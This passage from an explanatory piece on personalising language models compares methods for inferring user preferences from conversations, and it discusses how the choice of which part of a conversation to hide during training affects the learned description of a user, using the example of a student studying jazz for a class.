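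| *UPSHIFT* | Reactions to answers | Improved on new topics | Needs each user's past conversations |
| Recon | What a person says next | Improved on new conversations | Needs each person's past messages |
| *WikiPersonas* | Choices between answers | Harder for some kinds of people, such as politicians | Improved with good personas |

None of these methods trains a model on conversations where topics and reactions suggest different preferences. AlignXplore nearly avoids this problem because each choice is between two replies to the same post, so the topic alone can't reveal which reply the user preferred. But this also limits what a model can infer from the choice about the user's interests.

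A developer could adapt the approach to conversation by hiding part of it and rewarding descriptions that help another model predict the missing part. The choice of what to hide would strongly affect what the model learns. After three jazz questions, the student may well ask a fourth because the assignment isn't finished. Rewarding descriptions that help predict the next question could therefore teach a model to describe the student as a jazz fan.

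Hiding only the reactions would give a better signal, because the description would then have to help predict them. "Likes woodworking, studying jazz for a class" would correctly predict that the student will reply flatly to an answer about jazz and with delight to one about woodworking, while "likes jazz" would predict the wrong reactions.
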